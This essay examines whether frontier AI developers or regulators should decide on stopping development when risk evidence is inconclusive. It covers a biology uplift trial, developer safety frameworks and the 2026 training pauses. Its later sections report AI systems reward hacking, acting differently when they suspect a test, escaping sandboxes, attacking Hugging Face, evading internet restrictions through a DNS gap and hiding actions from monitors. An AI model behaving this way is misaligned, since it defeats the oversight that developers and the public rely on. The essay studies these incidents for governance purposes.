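# Who should decide when to stop frontier AI development if the evidence of risk is inconclusive: the developer or the regulator?

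## What is being decided, and who could decide it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Most are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company that trains a model is its developer. Developers and outside testers try to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems, or act in ways its operators can no longer control. These tests are often inconclusive. Someone then has to decide whether to continue or stop development, and people disagree about whether that should be the developer, weighing its own evidence, or a regulator, a public authority whose rules the developer must follow.

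A stop can mean any of four things:

- Halting a training run, so that the more capable model never comes into existence.
- Halting internal use. Developers often put their newest systems to work in-house first, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice than about public releases.
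- Holding back a release while the developer keeps the model.
- Withdrawing a model that is already on sale. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once it has published the weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can keep a copy.

Evidence is inconclusive when it is compatible with both acceptable and unacceptable levels of risk. Deciding on such evidence can lead to a wrongful stop, which halts development of a model that was safe enough, or a wrongful go-ahead, which continues development of one that was not.

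### Four questions that the debate runs together

The question of whether companies or governments should be in charge combines at least four questions, which can have different answers.

- Who writes the stopping criterion, the condition, stated in advance, that makes a stop mandatory? In US aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers have mostly written their own criteria, in documents that they call safety frameworks.
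- Who judges whether the condition holds? It could be the developer's staff, a regulator, or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. The judge may ask for a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and so may create a false sense of safety.
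- What is the default, i.e. what happens when the evidence does not settle the matter? It can be going on or stopping.
- Who can enforce a stop? A developer can simply halt its own work, but it can also change its mind. A regulator needs legal powers, and it needs to know that there is something to halt.

Companies and regulators often share such decisions in other industries, and that seems possible here too. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest for instance that a company whose model exceeds a set limit could have to notify its board or the regulator, either of whom might hold a veto. A government could also write the criterion and let the company judge whether it has been met, or the other way round. When the evidence is inconclusive, the default probably matters most of the four, because the criterion has failed to give an answer.

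### Why tests measure capability instead of risk

Ideally, a stopping criterion would specify a level of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. US aviation guidance says the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

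Frontier AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate the risk, and the knowledge needed to estimate it is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might want to misuse a model, what those people are capable of and where society is vulnerable.

So developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a stop, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, defends this choice as a compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It argues that the amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, while risk is what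 matters but is hard to estimate. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better indicator of danger than computation. Koessler and colleagues take a similar position. They want explicit risk limits to help set the capability thresholds, and they want companies to base decisions mainly on those thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve.

The substitution leaves two kinds of uncertainty. First, the harm a capability leads to depends on how many people want to do damage, how competent they are and how good the defences are. A threshold set without considering these factors may be far too strict or far too lax. Second, testers can misjudge the capability itself.

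Biology shows how that second problem has got worse. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, companies could until recently rely on benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, to help rule out danger because models scored below human experts. Then OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The benchmarks could no longer clearly rule out danger, but they didn't clearly establish it either, since a model that answers questions well may still be unable to get an untrained person through weeks of laboratory work.

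### A trial that left the matter open

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They trained participants only in safety. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

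Four of the 77 people with LLMs managed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes among 153 people, this is weak evidence that LLMs don't help. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The team had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

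Most of the secondary results lean towards some benefit. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group reached the step than in the other group. In a statistical model that pools all five tasks, the estimated uplift (the improvement in what people can do that comes from having the LLM) is 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is above zero. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than one registered beforehand, but it uses much more of the trial's data than a count of nine finishers does.

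Two later findings make the trial harder to rely on. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA task, much of the failure may have come from bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill. The original coding had 56 people in the LLM group requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded, but the notebooks show that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. These tasks differ from laboratory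 work, but some of the steps towards a weapon are also computer-based.

Even a precise uplift figure would need converting into an estimate of risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but it was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial with a fivefold uplift. These figures are judgements, and their spread suggests that the capability result does little to settle how large the risk is.

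### What three decision-makers would do with it

Suppose a developer has a new model ready, somewhat stronger than the ones in the trial, and the trial is the best evidence available.

A developer free to judge could give good reasons for either releasing the model or holding it back. It could justify release by pointing out that the main result shows no benefit from LLMs. The 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected far more (their median forecast for the LLM group was 27%, against the actual 5.2%), and the median estimate of the danger fell slightly among those who answered again afterwards. To justify holding the model back, the developer could cite the 85.5% probability of some uplift and the improvement in models since. An outsider would have trouble showing that either decision was wrong.

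Some developers bind themselves to a decision rule, and the wording of that rule then matters a great deal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, offers one such rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It counts uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. Under this rule, the biology trial's main result gives no reason to stop, because the difference was nowhere near significant. A large enough study can meet the standard, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in the radiological domain in their own study. But the rule requires the danger to be proven before it counts as a reason to stop.

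A rule-out standard reverses this. The developer treats a threshold as reached unless the evidence shows that it has not been. To apply it to the trial one needs a threshold, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful, so the following numbers are only illustrations:

- If the threshold is a doubling of success on a typical task, the developer can't rule it out, because the interval reaches 2.62. It has to add the safeguards that go with the threshold, or hold back the release until it has them.
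- If the threshold is a fivefold increase, the same data rule it out with room to spare, and the release goes ahead.
- If the threshold is threefold, the answer depends on the safety margin, the distance that the decision-maker keeps between the estimated risk and the accepted limit to allow for error. The gap between 2.62 and 3 looks thin for a model newer than the ones tested.

Developers are supposed to include such a margin under the EU's Code of Practice, but according to Ziosi and colleagues they often leave it out. A strict developer might refuse to use the trial for a newer model, because Hong and colleagues themselves caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

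A regulator who requires a stop for as long as the uncertainty lasts would block the release until there was better evidence, because the interval includes both harmless and worrying values. By a standard approximation, a trial would need between 600 and 700 participants, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the internet group's rate. The original trial took four people over a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during that time. By the time a larger trial finished, newer models would have replaced the one being held back. The models actually tested had been on sale for at least six months when the results appeared in February 2026, so the regulator could only have withdrawn them.

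METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, draws a more permissive lesson from this mismatch. It argues that releasing first and running thorough trials about every six months may be tolerable if the developer keeps the weights and can tighten the safeguards later, and if misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The argument fails if nobody can reverse the release or if a few months of exposure could be catastrophic. The trial was more or less supposed to help decide whether that much exposure could be catastrophic in biology.

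The choice of rule also changes what a developer gains from testing well. A small study makes a pass more likely under a significance test, because it rarely finds anything significant. Under a rule-out standard, it makes a pass less likely because its confidence interval is wide, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger study. A blanket stop gives the same incentive only if a feasible study would end the stop.

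### The short case for each side

The developer knows the model best. It has the training records, the unreleased versions and the logs of how people use the product, and its staff can run another test the next day. There are usually only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, which is too little time for an outside body that has to learn the system first. The developer may also be able to see why a result came out as it did. A regulator working from a summary of the biology trial would have seen only two figures, 5.2% and 6.6%. Distinguishing poor manual technique from bad advice took close reading of transcripts and a comparison with newer models.

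But the developer profits from continuing, while most of the people a serious accident would hurt have no say in the company. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to conclude afterwards that a risk was acceptable. Setting the limit in advance helps, but it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This can happen without dishonesty, though whether developers are in fact too optimistic is an empirical question. Given an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, someone with a launch date can quote the lower half as sincerely as someone without one can quote the upper half. Koessler and colleagues would have companies make most day-to-day decisions using capability thresholds, but they conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable.

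The developer's knowledge of the model is a reason to let it judge whether a criterion is met, or at least to give whoever judges the same access. Its conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else write the criterion and hold the power to enforce it. It's less clear what either implies for the default, which applies when the developer doesn't know enough to judge and the regulator has no better measurement.

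## How do developers decide when their own tests do not settle the matter?

So far, developers have mostly chosen for themselves what to do by default when test results are unclear. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and EU law now requires developers of the most capable models to have one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written some of the most detailed frameworks, and all three have had to apply them to unclear results.

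### Who makes the decision

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. After deciding, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

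Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one. It must also arrange one if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their comments before deciding.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO appoints, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework defines two levels for each type of risk. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development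 of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met the standard for that level.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds that should give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, which a governance body within the company must find adequate before release. Models that reach a critical level for automated AI research also need this review before large-scale internal use.

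### How sure does a developer have to be?

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had an explicit safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective computation (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to know how large the margin should be. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin.

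Anthropic replaced the number with a rule-out standard. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place. A model with unclear results therefore needed the safeguards. If they weren't ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, which left it to judge what was acceptable.

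The burden of proof in Anthropic's current policy varies by threshold. The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, applies as soon as it is plausible that a model could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The threshold for automated AI research counts as met "if we determine" that it has been, so it stays unmet if Anthropic can't tell. This change has received less attention than the change to Anthropic's pledge to pause, but it probably matters as much when the evidence is inconclusive.

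### Precaution with the safeguards ready

Anthropic first used the rule-out standard to switch on stronger safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In one small trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone. Anthropic released the model with its "ASL-3" protections, which combine tighter security around the model's weights with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests. It had published plans for these protections seven months earlier, according to its log.

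OpenAI did much the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. It added the safeguards and released both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level, but tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

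The main drawback of these safeguards is worse service for some legitimate users, which is much less of a burden than a stop. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request in one of those fields, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drawback seems to be shrinking, since Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version, and it says the filters are just as robust.

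None of these cases shows whether a developer would hold back a release because the safeguards weren't ready.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified the model as Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI responded to the uncertainty with a partial, temporary pause, and then with more safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, a halt at the Critical level ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI controls how long it lasts.

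### Judgements without a clear pass mark

The biological threshold in the Opus 4 case, which Anthropic now calls CB-1, concerns existing weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people) to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It is hard to imagine a safe test that would settle whether a model has reached CB-2.

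Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this judgement depends on exercises that take a lot of human work. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

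The exercise for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how the results can point in different directions. Participants worked with the model on one of two tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths:

- 13 of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
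- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
- No report, from this exercise or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, quotes the figures and agrees that the model is below CB-2, but objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that nobody knows what higher number would have changed the answer. He calls the whole process "a function of vibes". The low feasibility scores do support Anthropic's conclusion, since a substitute for a top specialist should produce plans that work. But without a pass mark set in advance, an outsider can't tell how close the model came to CB-2.

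In Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy for models and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but under a strict rule-out standard, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as reached because a poor test cannot rule it out. No such standard applied because harmful manipulation isn't among the four thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

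For misalignment, Anthropic writes something close to a safety case. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument of eight claims, with probabilities given in words, so readers have to guess what odds Anthropic has in mind. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment running through all their behaviour that nobody has noticed. One of the supporting claims is that the training methods were only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment.

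Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have since expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This drop is weaker evidence of improvement if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic also looked at training records, internal use, the model's inner workings and outside tests, and rated the risk as low.

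### The threshold for automated AI research

If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. Anthropic has had more trouble reaching a clear answer on this threshold than on any other.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold for research automation was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to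 if the model had crossed the threshold, but it still released the model.

Either of two conditions now meets the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, to two years' progress in one, that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, effective computation would grow ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

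The threshold is hard to apply because developers have to estimate both the pace of progress and its cause. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, an index of model capabilities had begun rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the bend in the curve. Most of that range is above 2. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers and judged that the threshold had not been crossed, though with less confidence than for earlier models. For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic pointed out that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability and was not close to replacing the research staff. Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but any error in the earlier judgement carries over.

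In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the definition. It no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives little reason to expect. The distinction is defensible, but Anthropic changed its own stopping criterion while approaching it.

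Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than the threshold factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate of roughly 1.9 that could be as high as 3. That range includes 2, so Anthropic would not meet a standard that required it to rule out having crossed the threshold. It could reasonably carry on as before if the standard instead required a determination that the threshold had been crossed.

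Anthropic then changed its conclusion. As it prepared to list its shares, it told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

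Basing a decision on expectations makes sense when measurements lag behind events, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts, and it has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

At the threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic alignment assessments and better testing of the filters. Meeting the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to halt training, internal use or release. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company was also considering changes to the policy to keep development under human control.

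### The pledge to pause

It might have done under the original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment of 2023: Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. In the current text, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

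- It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic then delays until its own precautions are at least as good.

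Both commitments depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic often won't have. Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy and relies on its best judgement instead. If the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, neither commitment binds Anthropic, and development continues by default. With several companies releasing models of similar strength, clear evidence of a lead seems hard to find, so the November determination probably doesn't trigger a delay. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

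Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would help create agreement about how dangerous particular models were. By its own account, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that did not happen, least of all in biology, and governments were slow to act. Inconclusive evidence was therefore part of the reason for giving up the pledge, because it is hard to justify a costly unilateral stop to staff, investors or the public when nobody can show that the model is dangerous.

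Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge was never as firm as people thought. He says earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making future agreements between developers and with governments harder. In a second post with the same title, he calls the new policy a plan of action and finds nothing in it likely to constrain the company. He also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's objection that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet the rules it recommends for the whole industry even while it is ahead.

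The collective action argument is strongest if competitors would continue development and are less careful. An outsider can't easily verify either condition, and every developer can make the same argument about the others. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. It says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. But Karnofsky's point weakens the critics' account of what was lost, because a company that can rewrite its pledge at any time was not firmly bound by the old one.

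### How the frameworks compare

The most detailed comparison of developers' safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The paper applies 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to the twelve published frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. They include a commitment to pause development or deployment if the necessary controls are not in place.

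Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that others already use. The gap between the best available practice and the median company was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%.

Several of the weak points matter when test results are unclear. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies use phrases like "may consider", and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against their competitors'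 could all lower their standards together.

The percentages measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues checked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by co-author Siméon Campos, and someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI would choose other criteria. The low scores given for vague wording are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check the text. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy, which would probably lose points for its weaker commitment to pause and might gain some for outside review.

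## What happened when developers stopped themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their own work several times in 2026. These halts are better evidence than the companies' frameworks of how they behave when they aren't sure a model is safe. Most of the halts affected training and testing. Neither company stopped altogether during the summer pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

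### Stops before the summer

In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. It was using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a set of tasks. Staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without really doing the task. For instance, the model added many disclaimers to collect a reward intended for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to an earlier copy of the model, changed the tasks and resumed training.

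Anthropic also held Mythos back for about four months, until June, because it considered the model's capabilities too dangerous for general release. This was the longest stop of the year. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic. The Next Web lists the release among Anthropic's contradictions because the company had called for an industry-wide slowdown while it was withholding the model.

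In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which its models train, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. Over the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set criteria in advance that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, but did not publish them.

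In its first stop of the summer, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The company had let some staff use the model, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting staff use the model again.

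### The August pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could resume.

It announced a further stop on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but much of the work on Astra was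 still on hold.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run also stayed on hold while the company sought more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI was applying something close to a rule-out standard for training, since it waited for evidence that the run would be safe. It later reported in *Path to Astra* that it started the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. It had not said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the smaller runs provided that evidence or the company simply felt it had waited long enough.

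The August announcement also contained a small rule for stopping by default. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones too. It restarted them after adding several protections, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

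*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post comparing the two companies' pauses, describes the RL pause as the more important of Anthropic's two and probably much more expensive. It also defends Anthropic's decision to release Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time, because the model had probably finished training well before and a pause in training gave no reason to hold it back unless new problems had turned up. That seems right, but it also means a developer can pause training for several weeks without customers noticing.

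### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions. It exploited a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report at length. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half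 hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covers this kind of alert, staff broke the rule about a month after OpenAI announced it.

The public learned of the pause on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) therefore connects the pause to the agents' behaviour, although OpenAI's report attributes it to the filtering gap. OpenAI told the press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

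OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which must run from the incident. The wider pause began somewhat later, so it may have lasted less than 11 days. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

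OpenAI had set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The second condition did not specify what result the red-teaming had to produce. Teams of AI agents found several ways to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, so the exercise was more than a formality. OpenAI then concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring detecting them. A stricter judge might have required that there be no known way at all, or that a second round of attacks find nothing.

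In an outside pilot review of some of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

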